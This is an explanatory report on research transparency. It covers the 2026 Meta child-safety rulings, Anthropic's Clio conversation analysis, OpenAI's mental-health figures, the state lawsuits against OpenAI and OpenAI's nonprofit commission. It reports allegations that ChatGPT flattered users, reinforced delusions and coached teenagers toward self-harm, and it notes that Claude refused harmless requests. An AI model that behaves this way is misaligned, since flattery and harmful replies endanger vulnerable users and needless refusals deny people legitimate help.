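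The first verdict came in New Mexico, where jurors considered whether public statements by Zuckerberg and other executives had misled users about safety. According to PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, they saw "a raft of Meta's internal correspondence and reports". On 24 March 2026 they found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

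A Los Angeles jury decided a different kind of case the next day. A 20-year-old woman, identified as KGM, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and blamed both for her mental health problems. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed the jury documents in which Zuckerberg and others described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta said teenage mental health was too complex to link to a single app, and AP (2026) reported in July that the company had appealed.

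A New Mexico judge then heard a second phase without a jury and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) orders Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people. The judgment cites the company's own research at length. In a 2019 test, teenagers held 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse. In a 2020 chat, an employee wrote that 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors came from the "People You May Know" feature. A 2022 presentation on late-night use classed 18.3% of weekly teenage Instagram users as showing signs of problematic use.

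These documents helped to establish what Meta knew, but the judge relied more on doctors, teachers and a state survey of pupils for evidence of the harm itself. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated from that survey that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health problem would not have had one without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies had not established cause and effect. The judge found their approach too narrow, but the accuracy of Ward's estimate depends on how well he accounted for other influences on teenagers' mental health.

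The judge also examined what Meta had told the public. Meta publishes regular reports on how often posts break its rules, but a demonstration in court showed that its home page did not link directly to the section containing them. An expert testified that the reports measure how well the company detects problems rather than how many users encounter them. Facebook's figures for Myanmar had the same weakness. The judge concluded that Meta's failure to give accurate and accessible information had helped create the nuisance. He ordered Meta to show banners in its apps linking to safety information, monthly for adults and weekly for teenagers. The company said it would appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

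The largest case went to federal trial in Oakland on 18 August and ended without a verdict eight days later, when Meta agreed to settle with nearly all the states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on rivals accepting similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to limit teenagers' use at night, hide like counts from them by default and offer them a feed without personalised recommendations. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it. Even the full sum is about a month's revenue for Meta, which took in $201 billion in 2025.

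### Fixing problems or avoiding evidence of them

Public exposure led Meta to make changes, but slowly. The New Mexico judge wrote that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit, and the settlement adds more. Neither the improvements nor the settlement would have been likely without the earlier disclosures, but almost five years passed between the newspaper's story and the settlement. Savage told senators that Meta improves child safety only under outside scrutiny, with features that it knows few people will use.

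There is also good evidence that Meta became warier of research. The six employees' documents and the sworn testimony of two of them fit Zuckerberg's 2021 warning, though he had blamed critics for the danger rather than presenting it as his company's choice. Still, Meta did not stop its research entirely. The late-night study dates from almost a year after the leak, and a presentation from June 2023 reported that younger users were the most likely to feel that the apps interfered with their lives. Meta's own lawyers submitted the late-night study as evidence, perhaps because it showed that the company was paying attention.

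The reported restrictions were tightest on research whose findings could legally oblige Meta to act. American law forbids companies to knowingly collect personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, so a company has to act if it confirms that a user is ten, but can say it didn't know if it never finds out. This gave Meta a reason to avoid studying users' ages even before Haugen's disclosures, though the leak probably made its lawyers more careful.

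The penalties of 2026 could push companies to disclose more or to do less research. New Mexico's jury punished Meta for misleading users, and a company could avoid that either by telling users what it finds or by having no findings to conceal. Publishing unfavourable results early would be better, but it harms the company immediately, whereas a lawsuit may never come. A legislature could remove the incentive to avoid research by requiring certain measurements, such as Béjar's weekly survey. Courts have begun to do this in a small way. The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to report every year how much new child abuse imagery it detects.

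### Studies by invitation

Before the leak, Meta had also tried bringing in outside researchers. In 2020 it invited two academics, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's presidential election. They recruited 15 more academics, who worked with Meta's own researchers. Meta paid for the project but did not pay the academics. The teams registered their hypotheses and methods before seeing results, and the academics who led each paper had the final say over its text. Meta could review drafts for privacy and legal problems, but it could not suppress findings because it disliked them. Meta employees kept control of the raw data and ran the analyses.

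The experiments randomly assigned consenting adults to a changed version of Facebook or Instagram and compared them with people whose version stayed the same. Surveys before and after measured their opinions. Random assignment gives much better evidence of cause and effect than asking people what they think Instagram does to them. Besides the experiment that removed reshared posts, the teams have published results from three others.

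| What the researchers changed | Volunteers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Showed posts in order of time for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | Less time on the apps and more posts from untrustworthy sources; no detectable change in polarisation |
| Cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less uncivil language; no detectable change in attitudes |
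| Paid people to leave the app for six weeks before the election | About 20,000 on Facebook, 16,000 on Instagram | Less political activity online; little or no change in polarisation |

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, presented the first results in 2023 as further evidence that the platforms' key features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. That is a reasonable account of a few months in one campaign, but the experiments included no teenagers and could not show how fifteen years of social media had affected politics, since the comparison groups had lived through those years too.

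Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, because Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. Meta's employees knew what data the company held and how its systems worked, while the academics could ask only for what they knew existed. For example, outsiders who had never heard of Project Horton would not ask why it stopped.

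A dispute in 2024 concerned a change Meta made to Facebook's ranking of posts during an experiment on time-ordered feeds. After the election, Facebook adjusted the ranking to slow false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues calculated that these emergency measures had cut users' exposure to misinformation by about a quarter. The experiment compared time-ordered feeds with Facebook's standard ranking, which was unusually strict for part of the three-month study. A reader could wrongly conclude from the results that Facebook's algorithm ordinarily protects people from untrustworthy news.

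Meta replied that it had announced its election measures publicly at the time. The study's academics said they had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Both points are true, but neither helps a reader who saw only the headline finding. The emergency measures also do little to weaken the result on polarisation, which held across several quite different experiments. But the dispute shows how much invited researchers depend on the company, which can change what they are studying at any time and for good reasons.

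### Access that the company cannot refuse

The American cases of 2026 took some of this control away from Meta. The New Mexico judge ordered it to keep its existing research programmes open, including a searchable library of public posts, and let university oversight boards decide which researchers and projects qualify. He refused the state's request for a permanent monitor because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure or what would count as a pass.

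Under the settlement, Meta and the states must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to staff, raw data and internal documents and can report concerns directly to the attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but need not follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents could not judge the apps for themselves. Meta also says the settlement will fund an independent research foundation, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*.

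Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data that a company does not publish, without depending on a lawsuit. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The project must concern a risk that the law covers, such as harm to minors or to elections.

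A researcher who wants Instagram data applies through an EU portal, and the regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters, decides whether the application meets the conditions. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, so the first applicants could wait until well into 2026. If it approves the application, it sends Meta a formal request. Meta then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator rules on the objection. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

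The rules also address Wagner's complaint that academics did not know what to ask for. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold, and researchers may request, for example, results from tests of new features. Meta could therefore have to give researchers test results that in 2019 would have stayed on an internal message board.

A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is publicly visible on platforms, and the European Commission has begun enforcing it. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too burdensome for researchers to obtain. In December, it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

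Article 40 does not let researchers make a company carry out a study. They could request records of when teenagers use Instagram at night, because Meta needs those records to run the service. But if Meta stopped its staff from finding out what percentage of children were harmed in virtual reality, as Savage testified, researchers would have no figure to request.

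## How Anthropic and OpenAI study what people do with their chatbots

AI companies store far more text than their employees could read, but unlike Facebook in Myanmar, they have software that can read it cheaply in many languages. The industry still discloses little about how people use its models, though Anthropic and OpenAI have published several large studies since 2024. These studies describe in detail what people ask chatbots for, but contain much less about what happens to people afterwards. Nine American states are now suing OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT.

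### How software reads a million conversations

Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool turns private conversations into a list of topics with a count for each. One of those conversations might be from a tenant who tells Claude her landlord's name and her own address, and asks how long she has to contest an eviction.

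A small, cheap version of Claude reads a user's conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. Anthropic calls these features facets. It instructs the model to leave out names, places and anything else that could identify the user, so the model might write only that the user wanted help contesting an eviction.

Clio then converts that summary into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map where summaries with similar meanings are close together. A standard method called k-means sorts the summaries into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points on the map, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The tenant's conversation would probably be grouped with other housing disputes. Anthropic keeps the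 number of groups secret because spammers could use it to work out how much they can send before they show up as their own group.

Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a more capable version of Claude reads a sample of 50 summaries from the group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another automated check removes any group whose description still contains private information, including details that point to a small business or a village of 100 people. Claude arranges the remaining groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings. An analyst sees the titles, descriptions and counts, but no conversations. Anthropic estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

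To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 imaginary conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language tested, including Armenian and Georgian. The test did not include Burmese, and Claude may sort conversations it wrote itself more accurately than real ones with slang and spelling mistakes.

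Anthropic tested Clio's privacy on 5,000 real conversations, using a model to score how much private information remained at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or small group, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from Clio's output. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that they failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) are less confident in Clio's privacy because they recovered private details from invented medical chats in their own copy of it. They also think the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

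The promise that nobody reads the conversations applies to research. But when Anthropic looks for misuse, it runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read conversations that the company's systems have flagged.

### What people ask for

In the first Clio study, Tamkin and colleagues analysed a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro versions over eight days in October 2024. The largest category was building websites and mobile apps, at just over 10%. Conversations in Japanese were more likely than others to be about elderly care.

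Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found a different pattern among ChatGPT's users in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which follows the consumer version from its launch in 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers used software to classify the conversations, which numbered 1.5 million according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Nearly 80% of conversations were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and only a small share were for programming. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author, called the pattern "more wholesome and practical than I expected" in Harvard Gazette's *ChatGPT usage appears ‘more wholesome and practical’ than researchers expected* (2025).

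Anthropic's regular series, the Economic Index, matches Claude conversations to occupational tasks. The March 2026 edition drew on a single week in February, but Anthropic sampled continuously for the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), so it could track use by the hour. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. and requests for recipes at around 6 p.m. The personal share of conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A classifier also recorded what people got from each conversation. Explanations were the most common result, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

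None of this measures whether Claude makes people better or worse off, so Anthropic has also started asking users. In December 2025, an AI system called Anthropic Interviewer interviewed almost 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. They reported large productivity gains but also worried about losing their jobs to AI, particularly those early in their careers or in occupations where Claude already does the most work.

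A survey Anthropic launched in April 2026 also linked people's answers to how they used Claude. Among about 9,700 respondents, 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job within a year, and more than a third gave a junior colleague a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs. People who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were the most optimistic about their own prospects. But about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied, which excluded people who had tried Claude briefly and given up.

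How often people use a chatbot for a task is also a poor measure of how much the task matters to them. Anthropic's study of scientific researchers, published on 5 November 2026, covered 207,049 Claude sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions, though the scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

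### Users in crisis

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% show signs of planning or intending suicide, and the same share show heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of the study with Deming, so 0.15% is more than a million people.

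These estimates could be well off, because something so rare is hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a figure of 0.1%, two-thirds of the number OpenAI reported for suicide. The figures also cannot show whether ChatGPT made these people worse, since many would have been in crisis without it.

OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. It said the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% in tests about psychosis and from 77% to 91% in tests about suicide. OpenAI wrote the rules and the tests, and it chose difficult cases. Even so, the earlier model, GPT-5, had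 failed nearly three-quarters of the psychosis tests while hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company was still working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5.

OpenAI was more open here than Meta was before the 2021 leak. But it reported the drop in bad replies as a percentage, so readers can't tell how many of those million people had received one.

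### What the conversations leave out

The tenant's wrong eviction date would probably not show up as a problem in any of these studies. Clio would count her conversation under housing or legal questions, and Tamkin and colleagues say it cannot track a conversation's effects in the real world. It is also unsuited to rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because the minimum group sizes that protect privacy remove them from the results.

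If someone uses the chatbot on their city's housing website, the conversation might not be in the data. A city would normally connect its site to a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The first Clio study left out all such business traffic. The June Economic Index includes API requests sent directly through Anthropic, but its Clio analysis excludes organisations that have agreements with the company to keep none of their data. These may include the hospitals, banks and public offices where a mistake would do the most damage.

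Companies see even less of what people do with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone who runs one on their own computer sends nothing back to the company that trained it. Findings about Claude or ChatGPT may not apply to these users, particularly those who chose an open model because those chatbots refused their requests.

People who never use a chatbot can still be harmed by someone else's use of it. For example, if a man asks a model to write threatening messages to his former partner, she appears in the data only as part of his conversation, if at all. Anthropic's interviews and survey also could not reach her unless she used Claude.

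### Who chooses the questions

The companies have decided most of what these studies measure. All seven of the ChatGPT study's authors except Deming had positions at OpenAI, some alongside university posts, according to the affiliations in *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. A company's economists are more likely to ask how a product creates value than how often its legal advice is wrong, though their affiliations are no reason to doubt their counts.

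Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. In spring 2026, it let three outside groups choose their own questions. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations.

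The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. People were most likely to bring these tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. If this is right, the tenant is a fairly typical user, and the accuracy of legal answers matters more than a list of popular topics would suggest.

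The Oxford group's early results link users' moods to Claude's behaviour. For example, users were more positive when Claude was warm, though the study cannot show which caused the other. METR's first results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, but these results depend on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without it.

Anthropic's agreements allowed it to review the work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that could help people break its rules. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. These terms are better than many companies offer, but the arrangement shares some weaknesses with Meta's 2020 election studies. Anthropic picked research groups it already knew, paid for the analysis, ran it on its own servers and had the final say over which results to release to them. It removed or edited 1.8%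 to 3.3% of the groups of results in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. Anyone can now download the results the researchers received.

Outsiders still cannot check those results against the conversations, which makes Clio's mistakes hard for them to spot. If a question requires Claude to find a fault in every conversation, it will find one, however small. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a question about users' attitudes to running might lead Claude to decide that someone who asked for a book recommendation dislikes exercise. Clio's instructions also slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups.

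The researchers could practise on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But people in WildChat use chatbots more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations. The 94% accuracy figure applies only to topics. Anthropic had not tested how well Clio judges emotions or Claude's behaviour. A regulator would most want to know how common a harm is, but Anthropic advises against using Clio's groups to estimate this.

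### The states' lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, helped people plan violent attacks, and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves.

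The states are suing under consumer protection law, as New Mexico did in its case against Meta. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose risks it knew about. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want the courts to restrict work on AI models that improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, a demand that goes far beyond anything in the Meta cases.

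OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. The company said no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

The published studies don't settle this dispute. Most use of ChatGPT can be as wholesome as Deming found while a small fraction does serious harm, and even a small fraction of 700 million users is a lot of people. OpenAI can cite its mental health figures as evidence that it was open about the risk, and the states can cite them to argue that it knew by October 2025 how many vulnerable people were using ChatGPT. But the states allege that ChatGPT gave harmful replies, and the figures only describe its users' mental health.

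To test that allegation, a court would need conversations, complaints and internal test results from before and after the update, much as the New Mexico jury saw Meta's internal records. A lawsuit also lets families describe experiences that an average would hide. But lawyers choose the cases that best support their argument, so a lawsuit is no better than Clio at showing how common the harm is.

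### From findings to changes

Some findings about use have led to product changes. Using Clio, Anthropic found that many Claude accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to find faults in the filters that flag harmful conversations. The filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

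Anthropic has also used Clio to make Claude less likely to refuse harmless requests. Staff quoted by the programmer Simon Willison said they looked at the topics of conversations, then hired people to write training examples on those topics and generated more by computer. They said they did not train on the conversations themselves. Anthropic had its own reasons to fix both spam and needless refusals. The company also says its interviews help shape Claude, but this claim is too vague for an outsider to check.

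OpenAI made a more important change in response to users in distress. It updated the model and also revised the Model Spec. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* lists the additions to the Spec, which tell ChatGPT to support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming delusions and look for indirect signs of self-harm.

It is less clear that the usage figures prompted any of this. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. That month, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards sometimes failed and said it was working to make them reliable in long conversations. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that by early September the company had begun sending some conversations that showed acute distress to models that reason for longer before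 answering. OpenAI did not publish its estimates of how many users were in crisis until the end of October. The measurements probably helped engineers design the update and see whether it worked, but the death and the lawsuit had already made the problem hard to put off.

Outsiders have had some influence on Clio. Civil society organisations commented on it before its release, and Anthropic expanded its tests in other languages partly as a result. The privacy researchers at Imperial College found they could link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. Anthropic says it will substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group for future studies. That will protect people better but also hide more of the uncommon uses that outsiders might want to know about.

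## OpenAI's 2025 commission, where community groups met senior researchers

In 2025 a commission set up by OpenAI talked to the company's senior researchers and asked more than 500 people, mostly in California, what they would like to ask the company. Records of ChatGPT conversations don't show this. The commission's members believed that nobody in the AI industry had visited local communities in this way before. The exchange led to a large grant programme but revealed very little about how OpenAI makes decisions.

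### An advisory body in the middle of a dispute

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. OpenAI had been trying to change its structure since then, and by spring 2025 it wanted to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits, were scrutinising the plan. Elon Musk, a founder and early donor, was suing OpenAI.

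On 15 April OpenAI (2025) named four advisers to a commission on its nonprofit. Dolores Huerta co-founded the United Farm Workers union. Monica Lozano had published the Spanish-language newspaper La Opinión. Robert Ross, a doctor, had run the California Endowment, a large health foundation, for more than two decades. Jack Oliver, a lawyer and businessman, had co-chaired the anti-poverty campaign ONE. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, convened the group. OpenAI's biographies of the five mention no experience in AI research.

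The commission had 90 days to tell the board how OpenAI's philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues". Two days after the announcement, Goldman (2025) suggested in Fortune that OpenAI might care less about philanthropy than about winning public support for its restructuring. There were some grounds for that suspicion, since OpenAI had asked the commission how the nonprofit should help communities, but not whether it should keep control of the company. On 5 May, about three weeks into the commission's work, OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

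### What people asked

The commission held seven listening sessions and collected written answers to formal requests for input. By its own count it heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations, "representing over 7 million Americans". The 7 million are the people those organisations reach, and few of them can have known that anyone was speaking for them.

The list of participants includes farmworkers, food banks, school superintendents, a synagogue and the Teamsters union, along with AI policy groups such as AI Now and Encode AI. Those with close ties to the commissioners included the United Farm Workers, the Dolores Huerta Foundation, the California Endowment and the College Futures Foundation, which Lozano used to run. With only 90 days, the commissioners had good reason to start with people who already trusted them, but this made them less likely to hear from strangers.

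Many participants wanted training, jobs and money for local organisations. At a session in rural northern California, someone asked whether people could receive some of the income from their data. Participants across the sessions complained that companies and officials tend to consult the public after making decisions. Some distrusted the commission for the same reason, and the commissioners acknowledged this in their report.

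In an Associated Press article carried by Newsday, Zingale described a more basic complaint. Many people were inspired by OpenAI's mission but felt they didn't know how the company was pursuing it. They wanted to know what AI is, how companies develop it, and "where are the important choices being made and who's making them?" That last question cannot be answered through a grant programme, but OpenAI's senior researchers could have answered at least part of it.

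### What the commission learned from the researchers

The commission wrote that OpenAI had given it "unfettered access" to the company's most senior AI researchers. The commissioners initiated every meeting. They decided early on to have no contact with Altman, to protect their independence. They found the researchers humble and serious, and called the conversations "rigorous, reciprocal, and grounded in mutual accountability". They hoped other companies would copy the arrangement.

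But the commissioners did not name any researchers or say how many they met, how often, or what they discussed. They gave no example of a hard question, a disagreement or a changed mind. It is unclear whether anyone from the listening sessions met a researcher, because OpenAI had granted the access to the commission. The commissioners may have passed messages between the two groups, but they did not describe doing so.

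The only concrete detail in the commission's report about OpenAI's internal work is that staff were working with a health system to improve hepatitis C care. The report is 35 pages long but doesn't identify where OpenAI makes its important choices or who makes them. Calvin French-Owen's blog post, published the same month, was more informative about how the company decides what to build.

The commissioners may have kept the conversations private so researchers could speak freely, which would fit O'Neill's warning that publicity makes people less candid. They could still have published a list of topics, or the questions the researchers found difficult. OpenAI was more specific in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups of outside evaluators and described rules for their access and publications.

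The commissioners told the board that time with the researchers had convinced them that OpenAI's commitment to its mission "runs deep". They may be right, but sincere researchers can work for a company whose directors choose profit over safety, and the commissioners had not spoken to OpenAI's chief executive.

They said even less about what the researchers learned. More is known about a later visit by Concordia AI, a specialist AI safety group in Beijing. In October 2026 it briefed OpenAI's technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Drawing on Politico's reporting, Maxwell (2026) writes in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that American researchers asked whether China might slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. Such knowledge is useful to people whose employers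 often cite foreign competition, but Maxwell does not report that OpenAI changed anything afterwards.

### Does seeing how an institution decides build trust?

The commissioners came away trusting the researchers, but experiments on governments give little support for the idea that the public would trust OpenAI more if it were more open. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch scholar of public administration who co-wrote the 2017 review of government transparency, has run several of these experiments.

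In *Transparency of Public Decision-Making* (2010), Grimmelikhuijsen tested how people reacted to the minutes of a Dutch local council. Those who received more information thought the council was less competent than people who had not read the minutes. Those who received only a restricted version thought it was less honest. Real minutes contain bargaining and confusion, which may disappoint readers who expected better. The result for the restricted version suggests that a company may seem less honest if it publishes a little and visibly holds back the rest.

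He and three colleagues then ran parallel experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea for *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013). Transparency had weak effects on trust in both countries and sometimes reduced it. The negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. A company therefore can't assume that people everywhere will respond to openness in the same way.

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen asked people to imagine that an algorithm had helped officials refuse a visa or identify a suspected case of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, but the effects differed between the two cases.

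These experiments used short written materials about public bodies. Repeated conversations with an engineer could work differently, and people may judge a company by different standards than they judge a council. Higher trust is also a poor measure of success, because residents who read a muddled council's minutes and trust it less have understood it correctly. The commissioners' confidence in OpenAI would be more useful to others if they had explained what it was based on.

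### Fifty million dollars the next day

OpenAI's board published the commission's report on 17 July 2025. In an accompanying statement, the directors thanked the commissioners and called the communities' contributions "valuable input", but did not commit to any of the proposals. The next day, in *A $50 million fund to build with communities*, OpenAI announced funding for nonprofits and community organisations.

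The fund is the commission's clearest result. The commission had asked for fast emergency grants to community groups, and the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, later credited the fund to that recommendation in *Committing to communities* (2026). But OpenAI had probably started work on the fund before the report came out, since few organisations plan one of that size so quickly.

Applications opened in September. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 208 organisations received the first grants in December, totalling $40.5 million, to spend as they wished. The Foundation later awarded the remaining $9.5 million and committed another $50 million for 2026. The unrestricted grants fit the commission's advice, because communities had complained about having to adopt a funder's language and targets.

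The Foundation can afford much more. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with a stake in the company worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The original fund equals about 0.03% of that stake. The comparison is a little unfair, since the stake is held in shares and took its present form only in October 2025. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year.

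The grants could pay for useful work, such as the tools the commission suggested for warning tenants of possible eviction and helping them find legal aid. But the grants do not give recipients any say over OpenAI's models.

### Researchers in the field and reports in plain language

The commission's covering letter proposed a "Philanthropy Corps", in which OpenAI researchers and others would take their knowledge of AI into the field. A researcher who spent a month at a tenants' union might well discover the wrong eviction date. But the commissioners gave the idea only a sentence and described it as a way to deliver expertise, so anything the researchers learned would have been a side effect.

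They were more interested in mutual learning when they proposed that the nonprofit's staff, who give out grants and do not train models, spend part of their time in community organising, mutual aid or direct services. "Knowledge flows both ways," they wrote. Even if OpenAI had adopted the proposal immediately, it would not have included the engineers.

There is little sign that either the researcher corps or the staff rotation exists. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by five staff members of two advocacy groups, covers the Foundation's hiring and grants up to September 2026 and mentions neither. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, so it had almost no staff to rotate before then.

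The commission also wanted the nonprofit to report regularly, in plain language, on its grants and investments and on how public input was changing its behaviour. The reports would let people trace what happened to their suggestions, including why any were rejected, and the nonprofit would use them to admit mistakes. This would have addressed the complaint that consultation comes too late, because communities could have seen whether the nonprofit was still willing to change course when it consulted them.

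A weaker reporting duty came from the attorneys general. On 27 October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring in return for a list of commitments. The business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires it to publish reports at least once a year that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". OpenAI could probably comply with a promotional account of grants and new products, because the agreement does not require it to write plainly or explain what happened to public suggestions. The agreement also does not mention the commission.

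No such report had appeared by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain noted that the first was due soon. It listed eight topics that the company should cover, including when the nonprofit's safety committee had delayed a model, what the committee had heard about earlier security incidents, and how directors who sit on both boards deal with conflicting duties. The answers would do much to show Zingale's audiences who makes the important choices.

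### A report card, written by critics

The commissioners proposed that, after a year, an independent party should publish a report card on OpenAI and its competitors. It would assess whether the nonprofit had adopted a "people-first" charter, whether money had reached community organisations, whether communities had any real part in governance, and how the companies were responding to workers displaced by AI. They did not want the report card to be adversarial.

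Campaigners produced the nearest equivalents. Not For Private Gain checked twenty of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, using public information.

| Verdict in September 2026 | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The safety committee can halt a model's release |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
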